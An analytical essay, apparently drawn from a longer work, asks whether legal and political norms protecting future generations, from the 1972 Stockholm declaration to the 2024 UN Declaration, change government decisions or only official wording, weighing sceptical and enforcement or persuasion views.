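# Do Norms About Future Generations Change Behaviour or Only Wording?

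## What future-generation norms are and how a change in conduct is measured

A future-generation norm is a rule, written or customary, that people now living should act for the sake of people not yet born. Governments have put such rules into treaties, constitutions, statutes and budget laws since the 1940s. Scholars and officials disagree about whether the rules change what governments, firms and individuals do, or change little beyond the wording of official documents.

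Climate policy shows how much practice can differ from wording. In Article 3 of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, states agreed that they "should protect the climate system for the benefit of present and future generations". *Future Generations in Constitutional Law* (Fuente Bravo, 2020) groups this clause with several similar ones. Khalilur Rahman, president of the UN General Assembly, told the COP31 climate conference in November 2026 that global carbon emissions had reached a record 42 billion tonnes in 2025, according to Anews' *UN General Assembly head urges COP31 climate conference in Türkiye to focus* (2026). He added that the world is heading for 2.8°C of warming, compared with the 1.5°C that states named in the 2015 Paris Agreement.

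So a promise to protect something for future generations can stand for thirty years while that thing gets worse. But the record figure alone does not prove the promise useless. Without the Convention, emissions might have reached 42 billion tonnes anyway, or 50 billion, and we cannot tell which from the actual figure.

### What counts as a future-generation norm

A forecast that the sea will rise by half a metre is not a norm, because it contains no rule about what people should do. A woman who plants oaks for great-grandchildren she will never meet acts for future people, but her wish doesn't bind anyone else, so her son can fell the trees without breaking a rule. A city that bans coal fires so that its residents can breathe will also leave cleaner air to people born a century later, but it made the rule for its current residents.

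That last distinction blurs in practice, because most of the well-known texts name "present and future generations" together. A government that cleans up a river for the voters who swim in it fully complies with such a text, even if no minister considered future generations. Compliance is therefore weak evidence that the reference to future generations changed the government's conduct. Better test cases are policies that people alive today pay for and that mostly benefit later people, such as paying down public debt or sealing away waste that stays dangerous for centuries.

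Governments have not agreed on who future generations are. When UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, circulated a draft declaration on the subject in 1997, China asked whether the phrase meant children already born or people still to come, and said it preferred the first reading. For its own purposes, the UN's 2024 declaration defines them as "all those generations that do not yet exist". The legal commentary *Back to the Future?* welcomes that clarity, and notes that in climate lawsuits living children often stand in for the unborn. The difference matters for measurement because a government may adopt a policy that helps today's children to win their parents' votes, even if no norm about unborn people influenced it.

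### The wording from 1972 to 1997

International agreements have expressed concern for future generations since the 1940s. In *Protecting Future People's Future*, Alemanno (2024) cites the UN Charter of 1945, which aims to save "succeeding generations" from war, and the whaling convention of 1946. He counts more than thirty such treaties and declarations since then.

Most later texts copy their environmental wording from the United Nations (1972) declaration on the human environment, adopted at a conference in Stockholm. In it, states accepted a "solemn responsibility to protect and improve the environment for present and future generations". A second principle extended the duty to natural resources. States were to safeguard these through careful planning or management "as appropriate", which left each government to judge how much safeguarding it owed.

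The best-known statement of the idea comes from the World Commission on Environment and Development, or Brundtland Commission, which in 1987 defined sustainable development as development that serves present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". Alemanno credits this definition with speeding the recognition of a specific legal duty to future generations. As a standard of conduct, however, it does not specify which needs count, how many generations ahead to consider, or how much loss amounts to compromising. Fuente Bravo quotes the legal scholar P. M. Lawrence, who likewise criticises later treaty clauses for being vague and giving no guidance on how to balance the interests of the living against those of the unborn.

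UNESCO's 1997 declaration was the first attempt to treat the subject as a whole rather than as an aside in an environmental text. It grew out of a more radical declaration of the human rights of future generations, which non-governmental experts drew up at La Laguna, Spain, in 1994. UNESCO's Executive Board welcomed that document but asked whether the rights were moral or legal, individual or collective. According to Fuente Bravo, board members and experts then doubted whether people who do not exist can hold rights at all, and the drafters shifted the emphasis from the rights of the unborn to the responsibilities of the living. Article 1 accordingly makes present generations responsible for seeing that "the needs and interests of present and future generations are fully safeguarded". The later articles cover the environment, the human genome, cultural heritage, peace and education. During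 the drafting, Switzerland objected that UNESCO had no power in some of these fields.

The retreat from rights to responsibilities is partly practical. Somebody can go to court on behalf of a right's holder, so governments find it much easier to sign up to a responsibility that nobody in particular can claim.

### The UN Declaration on Future Generations

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* in September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to a longer agreement, the Pact for the Future. UN DESA's *Pact for the Future* reports that they did so by consensus, despite a last-minute amendment from Russia, Iran and a few other states.

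Its 32 numbered paragraphs contain ten guiding principles, thirteen pledges and nine kinds of action. The pledges cover peace, gender equality, the return of cultural property, migration, schooling, health and climate, and most of them would fit just as well in a programme for people alive today. None sets states a numerical target or a deadline. The actions are more specific to future generations. States commit to using foresight (the organised study of possible futures) in their planning, assessing how policies affect later generations, developing measures of progress beyond gross domestic product, and coordinating all of this across their ministries.

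*Back to the Future?* classes the Declaration as soft law, which creates no binding obligation. The commentary attributes the Declaration's vagueness to the negotiations, in which several authoritarian governments, backed by the developing countries' bloc, pressed for language about sustainable development instead of human rights. It concludes that the summit produced a call to action "without any intention of action whatsoever". UN officials are more favourable, describing the Declaration as the first international agreement to enshrine the interests of future generations. That claim seems to conflict with the 1997 UNESCO text, which governments also adopted and which uses almost the same phrase about safeguarding needs and interests.

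The most visible follow-up was to be a Special Envoy for Future Generations, a senior official who would argue for long-term thinking across the UN. The idea is old: United Nations University, the UN's research arm, finds a version of it in the Brundtland report. In the Declaration states went no further than to "take note" of the Secretary-General's proposal. What happened next is the best-documented test of the Declaration so far:

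- In October 2024 a senior UN official announced that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, would appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks", as Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, recalls.
- In March 2025, UN Geneva (2025) reported, Guterres promised the appointment for later that year.
- In June 2025 the member states' budget committee refused to create the post, and the proposed budget for 2026 left it out. United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* calls the refusal a mistake.
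- UN staff nevertheless finished the envoy's terms of reference. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, an entry in the organisation's online tracker of the Declaration, lists that task as complete and the appointment as "temporarily on hold", citing the UN's finances and its reform programme, UN80.

Tilbury, a former Commissioner for Future Generations in Gibraltar, found the UN post still on hold in August 2026. Money was short because the United States had withdrawn funding and the UN was seeking cuts of about a fifth. But one post costs little, and a tight budget tests whether the UN will act on its commitment to future generations.

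The less visible follow-up has been mixed. A network of officials responsible for future generations in each UN body was due by the end of June 2026. The United Nations' *Paragraph 31* listed it as in progress, and Tilbury still called it "incoming" in August. Two other tasks were due by 31 March 2026: gathering material for the Secretary-General's progress report, under the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(c)*, and giving technical help to states that ask for it, under the United Nations' *Paragraph 30*. Early that year, the tracker showed that neither had begun. Jamaica and the Netherlands, which had led the negotiation of the Declaration, convened a group of supportive states to press for more. The General Assembly will review the Declaration at a high-level meeting in 2028.

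More has happened outside the UN's own offices. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, presented it as a contribution to the Pact, and promised a progress report for early 2028. In *From Declaration to Delivery* (2026), the School of International Futures, a group that campaigns for the Declaration, describes national examples, including a committee for the future in Argentina's congress and a Dutch "Generation Test" for new policies.

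### Four levels of effect

A norm about future generations can have an effect at any of four levels: text, procedure, decision and outcome. These effects differ in kind, so a single count of "implementation" would obscure the differences between them.

Text is the wording that officials adopt. The Declaration is a change in text, as are the clauses on future generations that Alemanno reports in 81 of 196 national constitutions. Procedure is the set of steps officials follow before they decide. The Dutch Generation Test is an example, because it requires civil servants to examine a policy's long-term effects while drafting it.

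Conduct consists of decisions and outcomes. A decision is the choice itself. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the government's climate measures did too little to protect future generations, and gave it until the end of 2022 to improve the law. The UN budget committee's refusal to pay for an envoy was also a decision, but not in future generations' favour. An outcome is what then happens in the world, such as how much carbon enters the air, how many fish remain or how large the debt grows. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, observe that greenhouse gas emissions keep rising although 190 countries have pledged to move towards net zero.

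A change at one level does not guarantee a change at the next. Civil servants can complete a generation test for a bill that the minister has already settled on. Emissions can still rise after a parliament tightens its climate law if the winter is cold. Outcomes can also improve for reasons unrelated to the norm, as when a recession closes factories and cuts emissions.

Changes in decisions are harder to prove than changes in wording or procedure, which helps explain why so much of what supporters cite is text and procedure. Anyone can read a declaration or check that a committee exists. To show that a committee altered a vote, a researcher has to know how the vote would have gone without it. Tilbury defends the attention to procedure by arguing that lasting change comes through routine, with responsibilities assigned to named people and new questions added to standard forms. That is a reasonable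 expectation about future decisions, but it can be confirmed only by examining those decisions.

### What would have happened anyway

To measure whether a norm changed conduct, researchers need to know what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. They can't observe this, so they estimate it, usually from the same country before it adopted the norm or from other countries that never did. A hypothetical treaty shows how much the estimated effect depends on which comparison they choose.

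Suppose some states sign a treaty to cut emissions for the sake of future generations and others do not. Each group's emissions are indexed to 100 in the year of the treaty.

| | Ten years before | Year of the treaty | Ten years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 110 | 100 | 90 |
| Non-signatories | 107 | 100 | 93 |

The naive estimate looks only at the signatories after the treaty. Their emissions fell from 100 to 90, so the treaty gets credit for 10 points. But the non-signatories, who promised nothing, fell from 100 to 93 over the same years. Perhaps solar panels became cheap everywhere. Whatever the cause, those 7 points came without a signature, and if the signatories would have shared in them, the treaty can claim only the remainder:

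(100 − 90) − (100 − 93) = 10 − 7 = 3

Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. It assumes that without the treaty both groups would have changed by the same amount, and the first column of the table gives good reason to doubt that. In the decade before the treaty, the signatories had already cut 10 points, from 110 to 100, while the others cut 7. If each group had continued at the same pace, the signatories would have reached 90 without the treaty. Its effect would then be zero, and the 3-point difference would reflect only which states chose to sign.

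A norm can falsely appear to influence conduct when those who adopt it already meant to act as it requires. This is called a selection effect. States join agreements by choice, and those that find a promise easy to keep have the least reason to refuse it.

The comparison can also understate the treaty's effect. If the treaty led signatories to buy so many solar panels that the price fell worldwide, it also caused some of the non-signatories' 7-point cut. If it caused 2 of those points, the non-signatories would have cut only 5 on their own, and the comparison gives an effect of 5 instead of 3. The signatories may also have begun cutting early because they expected the treaty, in which case the treaty partly caused their steeper path. A researcher has to argue each of these points from the history of the case, since the arithmetic is the same whichever is true.

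Decoupling, unlike a selection effect, means adopting a rule on paper while practice goes on as before. For example, a ministry that must attach a statement on future generations to every bill might paste the same paragraph into each one and send parliament the bills it would have sent anyway. Under decoupling, adopters do not do what the norm requires, whereas under a selection effect they do it faithfully but would have done so without the norm. The norm can have no effect in either case, and because a selection effect can produce perfect compliance, a high compliance rate is weak evidence that the norm changed conduct.

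Such a comparison is difficult for the UN Declaration because states adopted it by consensus, leaving no group of non-signatories. IISD reports that speakers at a General Assembly meeting in July 2026 agreed that the Pact's success would depend on "tangible improvements in people's lives". An improvement between 2024 and 2028 would be a before-and-after figure, like the 10 in the example. Researchers could instead compare states that have done a great deal under the Declaration with states that have done little, but this would reintroduce the selection problem. The Netherlands, for example, has its Generation Test, but it also helped to lead the negotiations. A government that keen might well have introduced the test without any declaration.

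## The case that the norms change only wording

Sceptics suspect that most apparent successes of future-generation norms would have happened anyway, as the Dutch test might have. They doubt that a norm can change what a government does when the people it protects do not yet exist and so cannot vote, sue, pay or retaliate. Such a norm binds a government only if some person or institution today has both the motive and the power to enforce it, and few do. Governments can therefore choose texts that require little beyond what they already planned, take credit when they sign, and leave any remaining burden to their successors. This case draws on philosophy, political science and the sociology of organisations, and some parts of it are much stronger than others.

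### Unborn people have nothing to offer or withhold

If Canada raises a tariff in breach of a trade agreement, the United States can raise one in return. Nobody living in 2126 can punish or reward a government of 2026. Philosophers call what is missing reciprocity. Pakistan's Supreme Court has called future generations the "great silent majority", and Koistinen (2025), in *Litigating for the Future*, a study of climate lawsuits, notes that they have little or no economic and political power in the present.

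Some philosophers restore reciprocity indirectly by arguing that, since we cannot repay our ancestors for what they left us, we owe something similar to our descendants. *Climate Change and Justice between Nonoverlapping Generations* (2015) rejects this theory as too undemanding to explain why it is wrong to do very little about climate change. On a simple version of the theory, people who inherit a dirty river and pass on an equally dirty one have met their obligation. FitzPatrick, in *Climate Change and the Rights of Future Generations*, argues instead that justice does not depend on mutual advantage, so the rights of future people can bind us even though those people give us nothing. A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that we will do what we owe.

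Care for one's own descendants is a better objection, because it gives people a reason to act without being repaid. A child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100 and has parents who vote now. So the sceptic is wrong that nobody alive has a stake in harms that arrive this century.

The motive weakens with distance, though. A child born four generations from now will have up to sixteen great-great-grandparents, most of them strangers to one another. If one of them pays to seal a waste store, the other fifteen also get a safer descendant without paying, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. And a parent who wants to help a particular child can do so more reliably by leaving them a house than by voting for a carbon tax.

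### Somebody alive has to enforce the rule

Like future generations, infants cannot vote or hire a lawyer, but the law protects them fairly well because parents, guardians and prosecutors act for them. Campaigners want the same arrangement for future generations, with claimants to sue and officials to speak on their behalf.

Koistinen found that courts have responded unevenly. In *Aji P v Washington*, children and young people challenged the state's fossil-fuel energy and transport systems. The state's Court of Appeals said the present trouble had almost certainly arisen because neither law nor history offered a tradition of protecting nature for future generations. It then dismissed the case, holding that such decisions belonged to other branches of government.

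The European Court of Human Rights was more receptive in 2024, when it decided a climate case against Switzerland. According to Lawrence (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*, the court reasoned that future generations have "no possibility of participating" in the decisions that will affect them, and that this disadvantage justified looser rules on who may sue. The sceptic's argument also starts from the powerlessness of the unborn, but the court treated it as a reason to give power to others.

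The sceptic already grants that a norm binds when a living party enforces it, so none of this strictly refutes the sceptic's argument. But the argument doesn't account for norms that create their own enforcers, for instance through a clause that lets an association sue or a statute that pays an official's salary.

Sceptics have two answers. The first is that the people who grant such powers are alive and can take them back. The second is that an infant's guardian answers to a court and eventually to the grown child, whereas unborn people cannot dismiss a bad representative. Who is being represented is also unsettled. Pinto e Netto (2026), in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, asks who speaks for future generations, and points out that people constantly leave that category by being born.

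### States choose treaties they can keep

By the early 1990s a group of scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties, even with little threat of punishment. Two leading members, the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, weak administration or economic upheaval, and recommended technical help and transparency over sanctions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with their treaties but disputed the conclusion drawn from this. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few wrong notes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have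 switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose from a vast number of possible treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

To judge compliance, then, a researcher has to control for difficulty. Downs and colleagues call this difficulty depth of cooperation, and measure it by how far a treaty requires states "to depart from what they would have done in its absence". They suggest roughly estimating what states would have done from either the situation at signing or the trend in the years before. The choice matters. If the hypothetical emissions treaty described earlier had required the cut from 100 to 90, its depth would be 10 points measured from the situation at signing, but zero measured from the signatories' earlier trend.

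Their theory says that deeper treaties need heavier punishment. Let N be a state's yearly payoff without the treaty, C its payoff when both sides comply, and D its payoff in a year when it cheats and the other side does not. If the other side responds by suspending the treaty for k years, cheating does not pay as long as

D − C ≤ (C − N)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)

Here δ is the present value of one unit of benefit received a year from now. The left side is the one-off gain from cheating, and the right side is the benefit lost during the suspension. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, so a two-year suspension deters gains up to about 1.85 times the treaty's yearly benefit, and a permanent one deters gains up to 19 times that benefit. In their worked example, two states begin with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Sustaining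 a 5% cut requires the threat of a two-period suspension, and even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Tariff treaties are the easy case because the states that comply also enjoy the benefit. Suppose instead that the whole benefit goes to people not yet born. Then C is no larger than N, so the right side is at most zero, and a longer suspension adds nothing because no living government loses by it. A treaty survives only if nobody gains by breaking it. A deeper treaty needs a penalty from outside the bargain, such as a trade sanction. Real environmental treaties fall between these extremes because living people benefit from clean air too.

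The article's historical evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. The SALT II arms treaty allowed the superpowers' nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%, close to what both sides had planned. Most cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, enforcement became stronger too. Under the old system, a state that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members had used sanctions only once. Under the World Trade Organization, retaliation goes ahead unless every member votes against it.

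The START treaty is an awkward case for Downs and colleagues because it cut strategic warheads by 40% without provisions for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaty. That is fair, but if they can discount a deep treaty by changing the counterfactual, their opponents can change the counterfactual for a shallow one. They also concede that their argument "fizzles" if states are seldom tempted to cheat. They object to treating the good record of shallow treaties as proof that deep ones would work without enforcement, but they do not condemn shallow treaties themselves.

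### The credit comes early and the cost comes late

A prime minister who promises in 2026 to reach net zero emissions by 2050 gets the publicity in 2026, and will almost certainly have left office before the hardest cuts fall due. The successor gets less credit for making those cuts, and can pass them on again by announcing a new target. CUSP's *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term* describes political life in general as dominated by the short term. Timing also explains why governments sometimes sign texts that would be expensive to honour, a question the depth argument leaves open.

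A distant deadline can still constrain the people who inherit it, because opposition parties quote it and investors deciding whether to build a power station have to guess whether the government means it. Drafters can also bring part of the burden forward. Lawrence reports that in a 2025 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that states must avoid placing "disproportionate burdens on future generations", and must therefore take immediate and intermediate measures on the way to carbon neutrality. A step due in two years will probably fall on the minister who agreed to it. Near deadlines are therefore a useful sign of intent, and the pledges in the UN's 2024 Declaration lack them.

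### Officials can adopt a rule and carry on as before

Downs and colleagues explain why states keep undemanding promises, but an organisation can also make a demanding promise and fail to keep it for years. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders regard them as proper. Adopting these structures gives organisations legitimacy, which helps them get money and survive, whether or not the structures help anyone do the work. Where a structure would get in the way of the work, managers keep it separate from daily practice and avoid looking closely at the gap. They can do this without anyone lying, because everyone can assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith.

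Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell refined the idea in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) by distinguishing two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy and ignores it. In means–ends decoupling, staff carry out the policy diligently, with assessments, indicators and annual reports, but the work has little connection to the goal. Bromley and Powell think the second kind is becoming more common, because auditors and evaluators make it harder to ignore a policy outright. It is also harder to detect, because the paperwork is complete.

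Lawrence sees this danger in the International Court of Justice's climate opinion of July 2025. The Court held that states must give "due regard to the interests of future generations" when making policy to meet their climate obligations. It treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing law, and only its vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, concluded that states owe their climate obligations to future generations as well. Lawrence fears "box ticking", in which a government says it considered future people but doesn't adopt the policies that would protect them. This is a concern about a recent ruling, and Lawrence does not present it as a finding about how governments have responded.

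However, paperwork can have unintended effects. Once a ministry has written down how a policy will affect the coast in 2080, the policy's opponents can quote the document in court. Officials hired to fill in the forms may also come to believe in their purpose.

### Humphreys and the charge of diversion

The legal scholar Stephen Humphreys thinks that the words do harm, whereas the sceptics above think that they do too little. In *Against future generations*, he examines how climate debate uses ideas of sacrifice and legacy, scenarios of the future, and discounting (giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones). He concludes that appealing to future generations blurs important boundaries and means abandoning "concrete urgent existing responsibilities" to the living while nominally accepting duties to an unformed future.

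Carrillo-Santarelli and Seatzu (2024), in *The protection of future generations as a key to transform international law*, explain the politics of this charge before answering it. Talk of what "we" owe to "them" puts an oil company's shareholders and a farmer on a flooded delta in the same "we". Rich states can then use a vague commitment to future people to avoid what they owe to poor societies that suffer now and did little to cause the damage. Jones (2025), in *No Future for Future Generations*, finds a similar exclusion in "them", arguing that environmental law pictures only some humans as the future generations.

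Two replies to Humphreys appeared in the same journal in 2023. *In Defence of Future Generations*, by Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla, drew on indigenous law and environmental cases to argue that thinking about generations is broader than Humphreys allows, and that the language has "emancipatory power". The other was Lawrence's *International Law Must Respond to the Reality of Future Generations*. Carrillo-Santarelli and Seatzu cite both replies for decisions by courts and legislatures based on future-generations arguments. They add that the phrase "future generations" can change perceptions and mobilise activists, provided lawyers read it together with fairness among the living.

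Humphreys answered his critics in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023). Pinto e Netto credits him with showing that the subject needs deeper legal research, and argues that rights for future generations are neither necessary nor effective against climate change. Constitutions already place duties on the state that can protect future conditions, so nobody has to assign rights to people who do not exist.

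Humphreys's charge is hard to reconcile with the claim that these norms change nothing, because if invoking future generations draws money and attention away from people in need, it changes conduct for the worse. A researcher could check whether the governments that most often invoke future generations give less to countries already suffering from drought and floods. Humphreys argues from history and rhetoric, and the critics from law and legal practice, so their exchange does not answer that question. The interests of living and future people also do not always conflict, since a cut in emissions today helps both. They conflict most when one budget has to cover both, as when a finance ministry chooses between flood relief and a sea wall built to last two centuries.

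### What should happen if the sceptics are right

If the norms change only wording, texts and procedures that refer to future generations should keep multiplying, because they are easy to adopt and win praise. They have multiplied, but people who think the norms change behaviour expect the same growth, so it isn't evidence for either view over the other.

If the norms change only wording, costly decisions should stay as they were, whereas the opposing view predicts that they will change. The sceptic would have to concede part of the argument if governments under such a norm regularly paid for things that benefit few living people, comparable governments without the norm did not, and nobody had threatened a penalty. A single generous decision would not be enough, since some governments are generous without such a norm.

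Finally, the sceptic predicts that bodies that use real power on behalf of future generations will lose it. A committee that holds up bills is less likely to survive than one that only writes reports, because it antagonises the ministers who control its budget and the people it serves cannot vote to save it. Consistent with this, Israel let its parliamentary commission for future generations lapse and Hungary demoted its ombudsman. But governments also weaken auditors and anti-corruption agencies that trouble them, so such cases support the sceptic only if offices for future generations lose their powers more often than watchdogs that serve living people.

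## The case that the norms change conduct

Sceptics accept that a norm can bind a government if someone alive has the motive and the power to enforce it. Those who think norms about future generations change conduct build on that concession in two ways. On the enforcement view, wording changes decisions once it comes with a provision that penalises breaking the norm. On the persuasion view, wording can change conduct without penalties by slowly changing what officials consider acceptable. *Paths to Compliance* (2003), a study of the European Union, describes a similar split among scholars of international rules, some of whom recommend monitoring and sanctions while others prefer to help states that struggle to comply.

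### How an enforcement mechanism alters a choice

People who expect to be tempted can use what economists and psychologists call a commitment device to limit their later freedom or make it harder to change course. Odysseus used one when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Boston and Stuart (2015), in *Protecting the Rights of Future Generations*, apply the idea to governments. The strongest devices they describe are constitutional clauses. The weakest are election promises, which a government can break with no penalty beyond embarrassment and lost credibility. Statutes, agreements among several parties, trust funds, and pension schemes that tie each worker's benefit to their earnings fall in between.

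Suppose a finance minister has 100 million to spend before an election. The minister could seal an abandoned mine, which would keep arsenic out of the groundwater for two centuries, or fund a tax rebate, which would please voters by spring. A clause requiring the minister to respect future generations doesn't make either option more or less attractive.

With a penalty added, a court can fine the ministry 80 million if the mine stays open, and the minister sees a one-in-four chance that somebody will sue and win. The rebate now carries an expected fine of 20 million. That may sway a minister who was nearly undecided, but not one who badly needs the votes. If the case would take six years, the fine would fall on a successor, and the minister could ignore it.

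An earmarked fund changes what money is available. Suppose an earlier law made the mining company pay into a fund that the state may spend only on sealing the mine. The minister can't use that money for a rebate without publicly asking parliament to change the law. Earnings-related pensions are further protected because every future benefit has a living claimant who will object to losing it. But a fund only protects the money, and the minister can still leave it there without sealing the mine.

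A duty to give reasons is the mildest of these devices. Boston and Stuart suggest "posterity impact statements", regular reports on what a government is doing to protect its citizens' long-term interests. In the example, the minister would have to publish how leaving the mine open would affect people drinking the water in 2100. This changes the decision if the minister learns something new, or if an opponent or a judge can use the published reasons. A minister who can't find a publicly defensible reason for leaving the mine open may decide that sealing it is easier.

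Devices that bind later governments can also win support for long-term projects now. Voters are reluctant to pay for distant benefits when they doubt that governments will deliver them, so a credible promise that the next government cannot easily cancel a project makes them more willing to support it. But if a device is too rigid, a government facing an emergency will abandon it. Boston and Stuart think that devices short of a constitutional clause could shift the balance towards future interests only modestly, and they acknowledge that governments can always undo such commitments if they accept some political damage.

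### Why a constitution can bind later majorities

A government with 55% of the seats can repeal an ordinary statute on its own. If changing a constitutional clause takes two-thirds of the votes, the same government has to win over part of the opposition, and any group with more than a third of the seats can block the change. In many countries a court can also strike down statutes that conflict with the clause. The clause gives a veto to people alive at the time, not to future people, and those who hold it may use it for reasons that have nothing to do with future generations.

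Some countries cannot bind later majorities this firmly. In Westminster systems such as New Zealand's, a parliament can bind its successors on how they make laws but not on what the laws contain. Boston and Stuart would still add future generations to New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act, although judges cannot use that Act to overturn primary legislation. They concede that constitutional protections are better at preventing harm than at making governments invest in schools, research or infrastructure.

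Binding successors limits their democratic choice, which is awkward here because the clause is supposed to help the same people who must live under it without having voted for it. Boston and Stuart borrow the philosopher Axel Gosseries's description of such protections as a "double-edged sword". Thomas Jefferson believed that a majority could bind a country only while its members lived, and he calculated from mortality tables that each constitution should face revision after nineteen years.

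The clause could become a bad rule. A fixed cap on emissions, for example, could become pointless if engineers learn to bury carbon cheaply. Drafters can reduce this risk by protecting only basic needs, such as clean water, or by stating a general principle that judges can reinterpret. But a general principle gives unelected judges more power and ministries a vaguer target. Future people might also resent even a clause that suits them, because nobody asked them.

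An expiry date would restore their freedom, but it would also remove much of the reason for the clause, since few people will plan forty years ahead around a rule that may lapse in ten. A constitutional convention once a generation is a better compromise if the clause stays in force until a large, well-informed majority decides to change it.

Some defenders of entrenchment compare a constitution to a promise that Peter makes when sober to restrain Peter when drunk. Jon Elster, in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), doubts that the people who write constitutions are sober in this sense, because countries tend to write them in a crisis and the drafters often share the prejudices they ought to restrain. In Bulgaria, ethnic Bulgarians controlled the drafting in 1990–91 and adopted some of the most illiberal provisions in eastern Europe. Haste is also a problem.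 Spain's parliament drafted a constitutional debt limit in August 2011, while most citizens were on holiday, and adopted it that year without a referendum.

Leaving future generations unbound does not guarantee their freedom either. Boston and Stuart argue against Jefferson that if people now living drain an aquifer or let a species die out, no later majority can restore it by vote. This argument supports clauses against irreversible damage better than it supports limits on borrowing, because later taxpayers can repay a debt.

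### How a norm spreads without force

Commitment devices need a parliament that is willing to adopt them. The persuasion view tries to explain where that willingness comes from, which the enforcement view does not. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a "life cycle" in which a norm emerges, spreads rapidly and finally becomes a habit.

Norms emerge through people whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs. After seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant helped found what became the Red Cross and campaigned for the first Geneva Convention, which protected wounded soldiers and medical staff. Entrepreneurs like Dunant name a problem, find an organisation to work through and persuade some governments to adopt the norm first. Many act from empathy or conviction, so a campaign for future generations can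 begin even though those generations can offer nothing in return.

Finnemore and Sikkink find that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. Which states adopt it also matters. France and Britain, which made land mines, counted for more in the campaign to ban them than countries with no mines to give up.

The tipping point is followed by a "cascade", in which governments adopt the norm even without pressure at home. Their leaders want to belong, to think well of themselves and to have other states accept them as legitimate. Citizens also judge their own government by what other governments do. In the last stage people stop arguing about the norm, and professions teach it to their recruits as part of the job.

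Women's suffrage fits this pattern well. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, some without any domestic pressure. Support for a ban on land mines grew much faster, from 60 states in May 1997 to 124 that December.

About two-fifths of national constitutions mention future generations, but this doesn't show that the norms have passed the tipping point. The comparison with women's suffrage is misleading because a state that adopted suffrage had to let women vote, while a state can add a clause on future generations and decide everything as before. The number of constitutions with such a clause therefore doesn't show how many states have changed their decisions.

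The subject of these norms may also slow their spread. Finnemore and Sikkink report that norms spread best when they demand equal legal opportunity, or when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the causal chain from act to injury is short. Campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded, while a temperance campaign run by many of the same people did not. People not yet born are innocent, and a leaking waste store could injure them, but the causal chain from a power station running in 2026 to a death in 2126 is very long.

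### Why governments might keep a promise that nobody enforces

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives several reasons why states usually try to comply with the treaties they sign. Ministries have no time to keep recalculating whether each treaty still benefits the state, so they follow the rule unless somebody makes a case for breaking it. Years of negotiation may already have changed what officials see as the national interest. Officials also generally believe they ought to obey the law.

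When a state falls short of a norm, other states ask for an explanation. The state may reply that the text is ambiguous, that it lacks the means or that the change takes time. If the others accept this, they can clarify the text, send help or extend the deadline. If they don't, the state must keep defending itself to governments whose cooperation it needs.

This process can be cooperative, as it was with reporting under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. Four years after the signing, only about half of the members had fully reported their yearly consumption of these chemicals. The members appointed a group of experts, who found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help. The dispute over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which breached a treaty on missile defence, was more confrontational. The United States raised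 it for years, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. But the United States had also linked the matter to progress on further arms control, so persuasion alone does not explain the outcome.

In that dispute, the complaining government feared for its own security. A government is likely to press less hard over damage that no one will suffer for a century. Even perfect compliance may not help future people. Chayes and Chayes recall that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population still crashed.

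Publicity can also backfire. *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013), from the political science blog Duck of Minerva, discusses a model by Stephen Chaudoin in which announcing a breach may prompt the people who profit from it to act. An industry protected by a tariff, for example, learns from a ruling against the tariff that it needs to lobby harder. This is a particular problem for norms about future generations, because people who are not yet born cannot hire lobbyists to counter those of coal companies.

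### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

Politicians who don't care about future generations still find it useful to sound as if they do. Elster observes that self-interested groups tend to argue in public for impartial values. For example, large parties that would gain from majority voting talk about stable government, while small parties that would gain from proportional voting talk about democracy. Elster calls this effect of publicity "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", and *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* applies the idea to the drafting of Italy's constitution.

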